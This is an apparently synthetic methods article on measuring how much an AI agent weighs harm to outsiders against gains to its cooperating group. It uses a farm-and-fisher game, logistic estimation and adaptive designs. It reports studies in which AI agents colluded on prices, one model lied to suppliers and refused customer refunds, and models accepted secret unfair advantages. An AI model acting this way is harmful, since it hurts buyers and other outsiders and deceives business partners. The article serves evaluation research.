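# Estimating how much an AI agent values outsiders by varying group gains and outsider harm

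## Why cooperation alone does not show whom an agent cares about

Agents cooperate when they act together to reach an outcome that each prefers to acting alone. Researchers studying cooperation between AI systems have mostly measured what the cooperating agents gain. Many joint actions also harm people who take no part in them, and two agents that cooperate equally well with a partner may differ greatly in how much of that harm they are willing to cause. Economists use people's choices to estimate such differences between them, and some researchers now apply the same methods to language models.

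The problem appears in a small game where two AI agents manage neighbouring farms on a river. If both agree to drain a marsh, each farm earns 5 more points, but the drained water ruins the catch of a fisher downstream, who has no move in the game. If either agent declines, nothing changes for anyone.

The two agents are the *members*, the players in the cooperating group. The fisher is an *outsider*, someone whose payoff the group's action changes but who has no move. The lost catch is an *externality*, an effect of an action on someone who did not help choose it. *Group gain*, written G, is the total the members gain from acting jointly, compared with not doing so; here it is 5 + 5 = 10. *Outsider harm*, written H, is the total the outsiders lose from the same action. H is the same whether one fisher loses 10 points or five fishers lose 2 each. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely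 to be Cooperative* (2026), a position paper on AI agents in shared environments, treats externalities and outsiders as ordinary features of deployment, where interactions have effects that no single agent's objective accounts for and some affected parties have no meaningful control over the choices that shape them.

An agent's *outsider weight*, ω (omega), is how much it values one unit of an outsider's payoff relative to one unit of a member's. Saying that an agent "cares" about the fisher means only that its choices respond to what the fisher loses. An agent that counts the members equally acts jointly when the group's gain, G, exceeds ωH, where H is the harm to the outsider. If ω is 0.5 and the gain is 10, the agent drains the marsh when the harm is 16, which counts as 8, but declines when the harm is 24, which counts as 12.

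The assumption that the agent counts the members equally matters here. An agent that ignores its partner and gives the fisher's harm half the weight of its own payoff compares its own 5 points with half the harm, so it stops draining once the harm passes 10. An agent that values all three parties equally stops at the same point. Telling the two agents apart requires varying how the members split the gain as well as how large it is.

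### Where the two types part

Two values of ω are useful reference points. A *total-welfare maximiser* counts members and outsiders equally, so its ω is 1, while a *coalition-payoff maximiser* counts only members, so its ω is 0. With the group gain fixed at 10, the two agents choose as follows.

| Outsider harm (H) | Change in everyone's total (G − H) | Total-welfare maximiser (ω = 1) | Coalition-payoff maximiser (ω = 0) |
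|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 | drains | drains |
| 4 | +6 | drains | drains |
| 9 | +1 | drains | drains |
| 10 | 0 | indifferent | drains |
| 16 | −6 | declines | drains |
| 40 | −30 | declines | drains |

The two behave differently only when the harm exceeds the gain, so repeating the game with smaller harms will not distinguish them. The upper rows can still identify an agent that puts outsiders ahead of its own group, since an agent that declines at a harm of 9 must have an ω above 1. But an experimenter who wants to know whether an agent's ω is nearer to 0 or to 1 needs the lower rows, which most cooperation games lack.

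*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that shows how this happens. It tests six language models in four social dilemmas, games in which individual incentives pull the players away from the outcome that is best for all of them. Results are scored on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. Without added mechanisms to reward cooperation, the models nearly always defected and averaged 0.07. Playing repeatedly with the same partner raised the average to 0.59, handing decisions to a trusted mediator raised it to 0.70, and letting the players sign binding contracts about payments to each other raised it to 0.80. In a simulated population where users keep switching to the models that earn higher payoffs, all three averages rose to at least 0.99.

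Those effects are large and encouraging for anyone who wants agents to stop wasting joint gains. But every payoff in the score belongs to a player, so H is zero throughout and the score does not measure ω. The prompts also told each model to maximise its own points, and the models' written reasoning mostly justified cooperation as a way to do so. A high score therefore reflects skill at reaching agreements that earn points.

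The same skill at cooperating can be used to harm an outsider. In the benchmark's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players earn 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so mutual cooperation has a group gain of 2. If we add a buyer who loses 3 points whenever both players cooperate, the players' payoffs and score stay the same, but the total across all three parties is 1 point lower than if both defect. A contract that holds two players to cooperation would work equally well for holding two sellers to a high price.

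Tewolde and colleagues warn in their impact statement that mutually beneficial outcomes may be undesirable for society when the cooperating agents disregard other agents' utilities. They give collusion as an example and recommend using their research with caution. The concern dates back to at least 2020, when *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, an early research agenda, discussed how better cooperation can hurt those outside the cooperating group. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduced a cooperation benchmark based on the board game Diplomacy, conceded that nobody yet knew how to build cooperative capabilities while avoiding collusion against human overseers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes a section that treats collusion as cooperation that nobody outside the group should want.

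*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight Claude agents had identical wholesale costs and were each told to maximise their own profit. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. The agents cooperated effectively as sellers, and in a real market buyers would pay higher prices as a result. But because the agents were assigned to pursue profit, the result shows how they act with a seller's objective and leaves open what they would do if they could set the terms themselves.

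An outsider weight is useful even to a regulator who considers an agent's values beside the point, because it summarises conduct and can be estimated without looking inside the agent. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a study of price-setting language models, argues that raised prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produced them, and that regulators of human firms likewise target conduct because they cannot verify what executives were thinking. That is right as far as it goes, but an outsider weight also covers conduct under other payoffs. A regulator who has watched an agent behave well in a market where collusion would have gained it little has not learned what the agent will do when the gain is ten times as large.

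### What a number adds to a label

If a tester puts an agent in a tempting situation and records only whether it harms the outsider, instead of estimating ω, the result depends on the payoffs the tester chose. In the farm game with a harm of 16, agents with weights of 0, 0.25 and 0.5 all drain the marsh and get the same bad mark. If the harm is 30, the agent with a weight of 0.5 declines while the other two still drain it. The weights distinguish these agents because they determine how much harm each will impose for each point its group gains, up to 2 points at a weight of 0.5 and up to 4 at 0.25. Two laboratories that tested different agents at different payoffs could still compare the weights, provided the agents treat points in the two tests alike.

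A label also doesn't show why an agent refused. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, has models run competing vending machines at one location. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 suggested or joined a price cartel in all six arena games it played. Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, considered colluding about thirty times and decided against it each time. But Andon Labs also found Opus 5.5 lying to suppliers about what their competitors charged and refusing refunds to customers, and both groups are outside any cartel of sellers. An agent with a high, general outsider weight should not behave like that. The pattern fits a specific aversion to price-fixing better than an increased weight on customers, and that aversion may have little to do with how much anyone loses.

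Varying the payoffs would help to show whether an agent weighs harm against gain or follows a flat prohibition. An agent that weighs the two will cooperate when the harm is trivial and stop once the harm grows large enough. An agent that follows a prohibition will refuse at every level of harm, even when the harm is so small that refusing leaves everyone worse off on balance, and it may stop refusing when the same act is given another name. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) found something like the second pattern in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*. Only two of their twelve models turned down a secret advantage described as unfair to other players, and both accepted it when the wording was neutral.

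A weight, if reliable, is most useful for predicting choices nobody has tested. An agent with an ω of 0.5 should accept a project that earns its group 300 and costs outsiders 500, because it counts the outsiders' loss as 250. This prediction assumes that the weight stays constant as the stakes grow, which an experimenter can check by fitting the weight on some payoffs and predicting choices at others.

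There is some evidence that such predictions work for language models, and also that they have a limit. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains, for example lives saved in one country or another. They fitted a utility score to each outcome, then used the scores to predict choices they had left out of the fitting. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and 88.9% in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and domain. This is somewhat easier than predicting choices with ω, because each held-back pair recombined outcomes that already had scores, whereas ω has to apply to amounts of gain and harm that the agent has never seen.

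Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the scores predicted a different kind of behaviour. They gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. If the scores measured something like motivation, a model should write better for an outcome it had ranked high. Blind judges preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome in 51.2% of decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect differences in effort, since entries written after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of the time. So a weight estimated from choices between payoffs is decent evidence about further choices between payoffs, but researchers have to test separately whether it applies to an agent negotiating by email or writing code.

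### Reading a preference from choices

The underlying idea is *revealed preference*, which the economist Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her choice reveals that she ranks the first at least as high. Several such choices may contradict each other. For example, she may reveal that she prefers the first basket to the second and the second to a third, and then buy the third on a day when the first would have cost her less. Later economists developed this idea into a complete test, whose history *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces. The central result is Sydney Afriat's theorem of 1967: a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function if and only if it contains no contradiction of this sort. Real choices are often inconsistent, so economists also measure how consistent they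 are. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI models, describes an index based on how much the shopper's budgets must be reduced in the calculation to remove the contradictions. The smaller the reduction, the more consistent the choices.

In the farm game, an agent that drains the marsh at a harm of 16 but declines at a harm of 4, with the gain unchanged, is inconsistent, because no value of ω fits both choices. A coalition-payoff maximiser that drains the marsh every time is consistent, and so is a total-welfare maximiser, so consistency shows that a weight may exist but not how large it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* advises treating such tests on language models as diagnostics of a trained system, not as proof that the model has the kind of stable utility function that welfare economics needs.

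Measuring how much weight an agent gives outsiders requires *structural estimation*. The researcher writes down a utility function with one or more unknown numbers, presents choices that vary the relevant quantities, and finds the numbers that make the observed choices most likely. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this for attitudes to risk. They showed twelve models menus of investments, for example one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% against one with 12% and 20%, and had each model pick one with a single token of output. Because return and risk varied independently across menus, the researchers could estimate, as one number per model, how much extra return each model required to accept extra risk. All twelve were risk averse, to different degrees. An outsider weight can be estimated in the same way, with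 group gain in place of return and outsider harm in place of risk.

Choices are also noisy, so the researcher usually estimates the agent's *choice precision* along with its preference. Choice precision is how reliably the agent picks the option that the fitted function ranks higher. For models with open internals, Buchanan and Foster could read the scores that the model assigned to each answer before picking one. For closed models, they sampled the same choice repeatedly and made their estimates from how often the model picked each answer, as one would with human subjects.

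Their results also give reason for caution when estimating ω. The models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse on both counts. Yet moving an option to a different place in the menu, or adding a third option that no sensible investor would pick, changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the choice only when the model was close to indifferent. In the farm game, the agent is close to indifferent when G is close to ωH, and the estimate of ω depends on the point at which the agent switches from draining to declining. An experimenter who always lists "drain" first could therefore mistake an effect of list position for a difference in concern for the fisher, which is a good reason to shuffle the options and repeat each choice under several wordings.

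## A game that recovers the weight, worked through with numbers

An experimenter can use the farm game to estimate ω by varying the group's gain and the fisher's loss separately and recording the agent's choices. In the version below, the partner has already signed the agreement, so the agent alone decides whether the two farms drain the marsh. Because the agent doesn't have to predict what its partner will do, this is an *elicitation test*, a one-shot choice task built to measure a preference. The gain G is 4 or 8, split equally between the farms, and the harm H is 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16, which makes ten combinations, or cells. The last column shows G/H, the weight at which an agent would be indifferent.

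| G | H | ω = 0 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 1 | Indifferent at ω = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | drains | drains | drains | none |
| 4 | 2 | drains | drains | drains | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | drains | drains | indifferent | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | drains | indifferent | declines | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | drains | declines | declines | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | drains | drains | drains | none |
| 8 | 2 | drains | drains | drains | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | drains | drains | drains | 2 |
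| 8 | 8 | drains | drains | indifferent | 1 |
| 8 | 16 | drains | indifferent | declines | 0.5 |

Only three cells strictly separate a coalition-payoff maximiser from a total-welfare maximiser: harms of 8 and 16 at a gain of 4, and a harm of 16 at a gain of 8. In two more cells the total-welfare maximiser is indifferent, so either answer fits it. Both agents drain in the other five. Those five are still useful because an agent that declines at zero harm has probably misread the question or has no interest in the gain, and we couldn't detect either problem from the high-harm cells alone.

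The grid also has no cell that strictly separates ω = 0.5 from ω = 1, because wherever one of those agents has a definite preference, the other either shares it or is indifferent. Adding a harm of 12 at a gain of 8 would fix this, since the agent with ω = 0.5 counts that harm as 6 and drains, while the agent with ω = 1 counts it as 12 and declines.

Suppose an agent facing a gain of 8 drains at a harm of 8 and declines at a harm of 16. The first choice implies that 8 is at least 8ω, so ω is at most 1. The second implies that 8 is at most 16ω, so ω is at least 0.5. If the agent never makes mistakes, the ten cells cannot narrow that range. For example, agents with weights of 0.6 and 0.9 make the same choices in all ten, however often the experimenter repeats them. Narrowing the range requires new payoffs with a ratio of G to H between 0.5 and 1.

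### From frequencies to a weight

Most agents are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency turns out to be useful. Economists usually describe it with a *random-utility model*, in which the agent compares the values of the options after a random disturbance has shifted each one. Under the most common assumption about the disturbances, the probability of draining is a logistic function of the payoffs:

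P(drain) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + bG·G − bH·H)))

The sum b0 + bG·G − bH·H is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of draining to the probability of declining. The constant b0 is any leaning towards draining or declining that does not depend on the payoffs. If the agent values draining at G − ωH and has choice precision β, then bG = β and bH = βω. Dividing bH by bG cancels β, so ω = bH/bG.

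Buchanan and Foster show that a language model samples its next token using a rule of exactly this form. The model's internal scores for the answers, called logits, serve as the utilities, and the sampling temperature sets the size of the disturbance.

Here is how often an agent with a weight of 0.6, a precision of 0.5 and no leaning either way would drain the marsh:

| | H = 0 | H = 2 | H = 4 | H = 8 | H = 16 |
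|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G = 4 | 88% | 80% | 69% | 40% | 6% |
| G = 8 | 98% | 97% | 94% | 83% | 31% |

An experimenter who saw these frequencies could calculate the weight by hand from three cells. At a gain of 4 and no harm, the log-odds are 2.0. Raising the gain to 8 increases them to 4.0, so each point of gain adds 0.5. At a gain of 4, raising the harm from 0 to 8 lowers the log-odds from 2.0 to −0.4, so each point of harm subtracts 0.3. The weight is therefore 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The error-free agent's choices only narrowed the weight to a range. In practice, the experimenter uses all ten cells and has a computer find the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely.

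Comparing agents by bH alone would be a mistake. If one agent has coefficients of 0.5 on gain and 0.3 on harm, and another has 2 and 0.8, the second reacts more sharply to each point of harm, but its weight is only 0.4, compared with 0.6 for the first. Its harm coefficient is larger because it responds more consistently to both gain and harm. Hess and Train (2017) treat such differences in scale as a form of correlation in which a chooser's coefficients are all larger or all smaller together. The differences can be very large in language models. In the investment experiment of Buchanan and Foster, the scale of the most responsive model was nearly forty times that of the least responsive, while risk aversion varied by a factor of less than four.

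The logistic model also assumes that precision stays the same when the stakes change, which is doubtful for language models. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, a 2026 study of five models, multiplied every payoff in a game by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changed how often the models cooperated, and the effect depended on the language of the prompt, though the prompts' wording also differed somewhat between languages. Two of the ten cells allow a small check of the same kind, because one has a gain of 4 and a harm of 8 and the other has a gain of 8 and a harm of 16. With b0 at zero, doubling the stakes should double the log-odds from −0.4 to −0.8. If the log-odds stay the same, the agent is probably responding to the ratio of harm to gain, not the amounts.

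### How uncertain the ratio is

Because ω is one estimate divided by another, its uncertainty can behave badly. The usual approximation, the *delta method*, combines the variances of the two coefficients with their covariance:

Var(ω) ≈ (Var(bH) − 2ω·Cov(bG, bH) + ω²·Var(bG)) / bG²

The formula gives a large variance when the agent barely responds to gain, because bG² is in the denominator. A more serious problem is that its interval is always finite and symmetric, even when the data cannot rule out a bG of zero and ω could be almost anything. *A new baseline model for estimating willingness to pay* (Carson and Czajkowski, 2019) gives an example from the valuation of goods, where economists divide the coefficient on a good's feature by the coefficient on its cost. Both coefficients are 1, each is just significant at the 5% level, and their estimates have a correlation of 0.5. The delta method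 gives a 95% interval from 0.00 to 2.00, while simulating the ratio directly with 100 million draws gives a range from −0.52 to 4.29. If these were outsider weights, the first interval would suggest a rough estimate of 1, and the second would also allow for an agent that values outsiders far more than its own group.

If the experimenter asks the example agent each question in the ten-cell design 20 times, making 200 choices, the standard error of ω is about 0.13, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.85. Carson and Czajkowski cite an old rule of thumb that the delta method is adequate only when the denominator is more than 8.75 times its standard error. Here the denominator is the estimate of bG, which is only 4.2 times its standard error. Meeting the rule would take about 88 repetitions of each question.

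Most of that imprecision comes from having only two levels of gain, which makes it hard to distinguish a response to gain from a general tendency to drain. If the experimenter knew that b0 was zero, the standard error with 200 choices would fall from 0.13 to under 0.05. Part of this tendency can come from the position of the answers, which Buchanan and Foster corrected for by showing every menu a second time with the labels swapped. A preference for the first option shifts the log-odds the same way in both versions, while the payoffs shift them in opposite directions, so taking half the difference cancels the position effect. The experimenter still needs a wider spread of gains to account for a reluctance to drain marshes, because swapping the labels doesn't remove it.

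Carson and Czajkowski's remedy is to write the denominator as an exponential, so that it cannot be zero or negative. The ratio then has a proper mean and standard deviation, and its interval can be much narrower in small samples. Economists can justify this restriction for shoppers because, in economic theory, a higher price makes a good less attractive. Using it for an AI agent means assuming that the agent wants its group to gain. The experimenter should first check this in the cells with no harm, because ω has no meaning for an agent that does not respond to gain.

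### Payoffs that cannot reveal the weight

Suppose the experimenter varies the size of the marsh, and every additional acre earns the farms 1 point and costs the fisher 2. The stakes change from question to question, but H is always 2G. More generally, if H = kG in every cell, the part of the log-odds that depends on payoffs is

βG − βω·kG = β(1 − kω)·G

The choices depend on β and ω only through the product β(1 − kω), so agents with the same product behave identically, and no amount of data from this design can distinguish them. With k = 2, the product is 0.5 for an agent with a weight of 0 and a precision of 0.5, for one with a weight of 0.25 and a precision of 1, and for one with a weight of 0.4 and a precision of 2.5. The sign of the product shows only whether ω is below or above 1/k.

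This is a failure of *identification*, the condition that only one value of a parameter fits the choices a design can produce. Because b0 must also be estimated, varying the ratio of harm to gain is not quite enough. For example, if the harm is always 3 + 2G, the ratio varies, but every cell includes the same additional 3 points of harm, and b0 can absorb their effect. The experimenter needs at least three cells that do not lie on one straight line when G is plotted against H. The three cells used for the hand calculation meet this requirement. Their log-odds are b0 + 4bG, b0 + 8bG and b0 + 4bG − 8bH. Subtracting the first from the second gives 4bG, and subtracting the third from the first gives 8bH. These differences determine bG and bH, and b0 follows, so exactly one set of coefficients fits.

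Holding the gain fixed and varying only the harm also fails. The experimenter can estimate bH, but can estimate b0 and bG·G only as a sum, so they have no separate estimate of bG by which to divide bH.

A literature search found no experiment on AI agents that varies G and H independently and fits ω. The closest, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), varies only what the AI gives up by acting. Claude Opus 4.8 monitored conversations in which one AI agent used harsh language towards another. It could intervene, but the prompt said this would leave some number of other conversations unreviewed, which varied from 0 to 200. In the three of six conversations where this number made any difference, Claude always intervened when it was below 3 and did so less often as it rose. The paper did not quantify the benefit of intervening, so the results cannot show how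 many reviews Claude would give up for a benefit twice as large.

*Social Priors* (2026) has the opposite limitation. It fits one utility to each kind of task according to who benefits, but includes no amounts, so it ranks the user above a third party without giving a rate of exchange between them. In the original model, helping the user scores 1.57 above helping a third party, which on a logistic scale means choosing the user about 83% of the time, other things equal.

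Choices without any noise cause a different failure. The logistic model fits them better and better as both coefficients grow, so the most likely values are infinite, and the ratio can be anything in the interval that the choices allow. Software may still print a ratio, but it depends on when the fitting routine stopped. Some language models choose with almost no noise. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), GPT-6 Astra divided points evenly between two peers in 590 of 592 replies.

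Reading the logits avoids this problem in models with open internals. A model whose log-odds of draining are 10 will drain 99.995% of the time, and one whose log-odds are 6 will drain 99.8% of the time. A few dozen samples from each would look identical, but their logits differ clearly. This works less well for an agent that reasons at length before it answers, because its written reasoning has usually determined the choice by then. For such an agent, or for a closed model, the data support only an interval, which more finely spaced payoffs will narrow.

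### Other reasons to refuse

The basic model allows only one explanation for why an agent declines more often as harm rises. Several others are possible, and each can distort the estimate of ω unless the payoffs vary in a way that makes it detectable.

An agent may dislike causing any harm at all, whatever its size. Cassel and colleagues raise the possibility that Claude added protections for the models it was asked to experiment on because of a generic aversion to anything resembling harm. To model this, the researcher subtracts a fixed amount whenever H is above zero. Suppose an agent has a weight of 0.25 and a fixed aversion worth 4 points. At a gain of 4 it refuses even a harm of 2, which in the basic model implies a weight of at least 2. At a gain of 8 it keeps draining until the harm reaches 16, which implies a weight of 0.5. Both estimates overstate the true weight. Separating out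 the fixed aversion requires cells with no harm, cells with very small harms, and gains large enough to outweigh the aversion. If the agent still refuses at the largest gain in the design, the researcher cannot tell a strong aversion from an absolute rule.

Agents may also become less sensitive as harm grows, so going from 100 to 110 matters less than going from 0 to 10. The simplest way to allow for this is to replace H with H raised to a power γ (gamma) below 1. If γ is 0.5 and the multiplier in front is 2, harms of 4, 16 and 64 count as 4, 8 and 16. This agent switches from draining to declining at a harm of 4 when the gain is 4, and at a harm of 16 when the gain is 8. Under the basic model, the estimated weight would be 1 from the first switch and 0.5 from the second.

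A fixed aversion also makes the apparent weight fall as the stakes rise, and two levels of gain are not enough to distinguish it from diminishing sensitivity. An agent with a weight of one third and a fixed aversion of about 2.7 points has the same two switching points. At a third gain, of 16, the agent with the fixed aversion stops at a harm of 40, while the agent with diminishing sensitivity continues to 64, so offering a harm of 50 would distinguish them. An experimenter who plans to use ω to predict behaviour at higher stakes should run this test first, because the difference between the two agents grows with the stakes.

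### Many outsiders or one

Because H is a total, the number of outsiders who share the loss makes no difference in the basic model. People's choices do not seem to follow the total in this way. In *Us and Them*, Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues (2014) had 383 students in Munich choose to provide 0 to 10 units of a good. Each unit could raise the payoffs of the chooser and a poorer receiver, and took a fixed amount from every payer in a group. Each student saw only one group size, which was 1, 3, 6 or 40 payers. The total loss from each unit therefore grew with the size of the group.

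When the chooser also gained, moving from one payer to three cut provision by about a quarter. Adding more payers hardly changed it further. In games with nearly identical payoffs, students provided an average of 5.8 units with six payers and 5.7 with forty. With forty payers, the chooser and the receiver each gained about 5.7 tokens, while the total across all players fell by 216. Provision was similarly flat beyond three payers when the chooser had nothing to gain.

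The design has a possible flaw. In a larger group, each student's decision was less likely to count, which could have made students more willing to choose generously. But that should also have affected simpler games in which students shared money with the receiver at no cost to the payers, and the number of payers made no difference in those games.

The researchers later repeated the experiment with up to 32 payers, and *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016) reports the results. In one game, each unit gave the chooser and the receiver 1 point each and took 1 point from every payer. With 32 payers, students provided 5.6 units on average, creating gains of 11.2 points and losses of 179.2. If the chooser and receiver count as the group and utility is linear, anyone who provides the good with four payers has an ω of at most 0.5, because each unit produces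 2 points of gain and 4 of harm. With 32 payers, the limit is 0.0625. Average provision was about the same in both cases, so the upper limit on ω depends mostly on how many payers the experimenter included. The researchers estimated that about 65% of people were insensitive to group size in some way.

To find out whether an AI agent does the same, the experimenter can split a harm of 16 among one, four or sixteen fishers. In the fitted model, the harm term becomes the loss per fisher multiplied by the number of fishers raised to a power. A power of 1 means the agent responds only to the total loss, and a power of 0 means it responds to the loss of one representative fisher, regardless of how many there are. Estimating the power requires varying the number of fishers and the loss to each independently, for the same reason that G and H must vary independently. Showing some agents several group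 sizes in one session and others just one would also be sensible, because a chooser who sees the number change may pay more attention to it.

### Fairness and self-interest

An agent that dislikes inequality may refuse to drain because the fisher would end up poorer than the farmers, rather than because of the loss itself. The basic model only contains changes in payoffs, so it cannot represent this motive. An experiment can test for it by varying what everyone starts with. For example, suppose the farmers start with 10 points each and gain 4 each, while the fisher loses 8. If the fisher starts with 14, the farmers end with 14 each and the fisher with 6, which widens the gap. If the fisher starts with 30, the farmers end with 14 each and the fisher with 22, which narrows it. G and H are the same in both cases, so an agent with a fixed ω treats them alike, while one that objects to inequality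 will be more willing to drain in the second.

Some people care mainly about whoever ends up worst off, which can look like indifference to outsiders. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which models how people learn what others value, includes this motive in a utility function that combines a player's own payoff, the average of both players' payoffs and the lower of the two. Schumacher and colleagues sorted their students by their choices in the simple sharing games, and classed 32% as caring mostly about the worst-off person and 8% as caring mostly about the total. In a game where the chooser had no stake, the group focused on the total cut provision from 5.6 units with one payer to 0.1 with six, while the group focused on the worst-off person cut it only from 5.0 to 4.4. Adding payers did not change who was worst off, so this latter group had little reason to react. A model without starting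 payoffs would infer that they gave the payers a low weight.

Selfishness is harder to spot, because it changes what ω means. When the farmers always split the gain equally, an agent that cares only about its own farm drains in all ten cells, as a coalition-payoff maximiser does. To separate them, the experimenter keeps G at 8 and H at zero but changes the split. If the agent and its partner each get 4, both types drain. If the agent loses 2 and the partner gains 10, the coalition-payoff maximiser still drains, but the selfish agent declines.

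The fitted model then has separate coefficients for the agent's own gain, the partner's gain and the outsiders' harm. Suppose these are 1, 0.3 and 0.3. The agent gives its partner and the fisher the same weight and favours only itself. With equal splits, however, the experimenter would have seen a coefficient of 0.65 on the group's gain, the average of the first two, and reported an ω of about 0.46, as if the agent favoured its group over outsiders. Dividing the coefficient on the outsiders' harm by the one on the partner's gain therefore shows whether the group's boundary matters.

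An agent's own stake appears to affect language models' choices too. Chen had models divide ten points between a peer from their own group and one from another. On GPT-4.1 mini, a group label alone shifted the split by 6.2 points when the model could keep nothing, but by only 1.8 when it could keep points for itself. A design in which the agent has nothing at stake could therefore exaggerate its loyalty to other members of its group.

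### What the agent expects of its partner

Everything so far assumes the partner has already signed. Often the partner hasn't, as in the experiment where students' cooperation takes money from a bystander. If both farmers decide at the same time, the agent's choice also depends on how likely it thinks its partner is to agree.

Suppose an agent gains 8 points if it and its partner both sign, but loses 4 in wasted preparation if it signs alone. It gives the fisher no weight but believes its partner does. When there is no harm, it expects the partner to sign with probability 0.9, so signing is worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 4 = 6.8. When the harm is 16, it expects the partner to sign with probability 0.3, so signing is worth 0.3 × 8 − 0.7 × 4 = −0.4 and the agent declines. Its choices respond to the fisher's loss just as a caring agent's would, so the basic model would assign it a positive ω.

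Even when signing alone carries no penalty, the estimate of an agent's precision is distorted by its beliefs about its partner. An agent that expects its partner to sign half the time compares half the gain with half the weighted harm. The ratio of gain to weighted harm stays the same, but the log-odds of signing halve, just as they would if the agent were noisier. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) point out in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that cooperation may come from concern for the other player, hope of something in return or a wrong guess about what that player will do. Their model also has terms for short-sighted planning and occasional lapses.

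A researcher can account for beliefs by asking subjects what they expect others to do and putting the reported probabilities into the utility function. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) describes an experiment by van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) in which 136 subjects, mostly students, played 18 short games with varying payoffs and reported what they thought others would choose in each. With AI agents, it is easier to fix the partner's behaviour in advance and tell the agent what the partner will do, then run the simultaneous version as a separate test. Starting with the simultaneous version is riskier because a language model's stated belief may not be the one behind its choice.

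### Choosing the next payoff

Many questions in a fixed grid have predictable answers. In the logistic model, the information in a choice is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of draining. For the example agent, one choice at a gain of 4 and a harm of 8 gives about as much information as fourteen choices at a gain of 8 and no harm. An experimenter would therefore want to ask mostly about cells near indifference, but finding those cells requires knowing ω.

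How to choose the menus depends on what the experimenter can observe. Buchanan and Foster fitted a straight line to the logits of their open models, so the best menus depended only on the payoffs. They could therefore choose all 680 in advance, from 13,596 possible pairs, with an algorithm that kept return and risk from moving together. With sampled choices, the best menus also depend on the unknown parameters. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) makes this point about this kind of criterion for choosing questions, and suggests asking them in several rounds.

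If the agent makes no mistakes, each adaptive question can halve the range of possible weights. In this example, ω is assumed to be between 0 and 2, and the gain is fixed at 15. An agent with a weight of 0.6 accepts a harm of 15, so ω must be below 1, and refuses a harm of 30, so ω must be above 0.5. It then accepts a harm of 20, which lowers the upper limit to 0.75, and a harm of 24, which lowers it to 0.625. After four questions, ω is between 0.5 and 0.625, an interval a quarter as wide as the one from all ten cells of the grid.

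Halving fails if the agent makes one mistake, because all later questions then test weights in the wrong half. A safer method keeps a probability for each possible weight and updates it after every answer. Suppose the experimenter considers weights of 0, 0.5 and 1 equally likely and knows that the precision is 0.5. The agent declines at a gain of 8 and a harm of 16. An agent with a weight of 0 would decline 2% of the time, one with 0.5 half the time and one with 1 98% of the time, so the three probabilities become 1%, 33% and 65%. A question with no harm would have left all three unchanged. The next question should be one that agents with weights of 0.5 and 1 would usually answer differently, such as a harm of 12 at the same gain.

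*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) automates this procedure for people's attitudes to risk and delay. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a survey of 2,000 Americans, its questions were also quicker to answer and gave more stable results over time. Nothing in the method is specific to risk or delay, so it should also work for ω, although the size of the improvement may differ.

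Adaptive questions cluster near indifference, where the order and wording of the options influence a language model most, so label swapping matters even more than in a fixed design. The method also assumes the experimenter's utility function is correct. If the agent has a fixed aversion to harm that the function leaves out, the estimated weight will be precise but wrong. Keeping some trials on a fixed grid, with several levels of gain, can help the experimenter notice this error. Each question should also go to a fresh session, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiment, so that the agent cannot infer from earlier questions what the experimenter is looking for.

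## Students whose cooperation takes money from a bystander

Economists have run a game much like the farm game with people. In *Conditional Cooperation With Negative Externalities*, a preprint from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, Engel and Zhurakhovska (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating took money from a third participant who made no decisions. The size of the loss did not significantly affect how often the players cooperated. In February 2014 the same researchers ran the game again, showing each player only one size of loss, and cooperation fell steeply.

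### What the payoffs can reveal

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The table gives the payoffs in euros to the player, the partner and the outsider, in that order, where h is the harm.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5, 5, −h | 0, 10, −h |
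| Player defects | 10, 0, −h | 2.45, 2.45, 0 |

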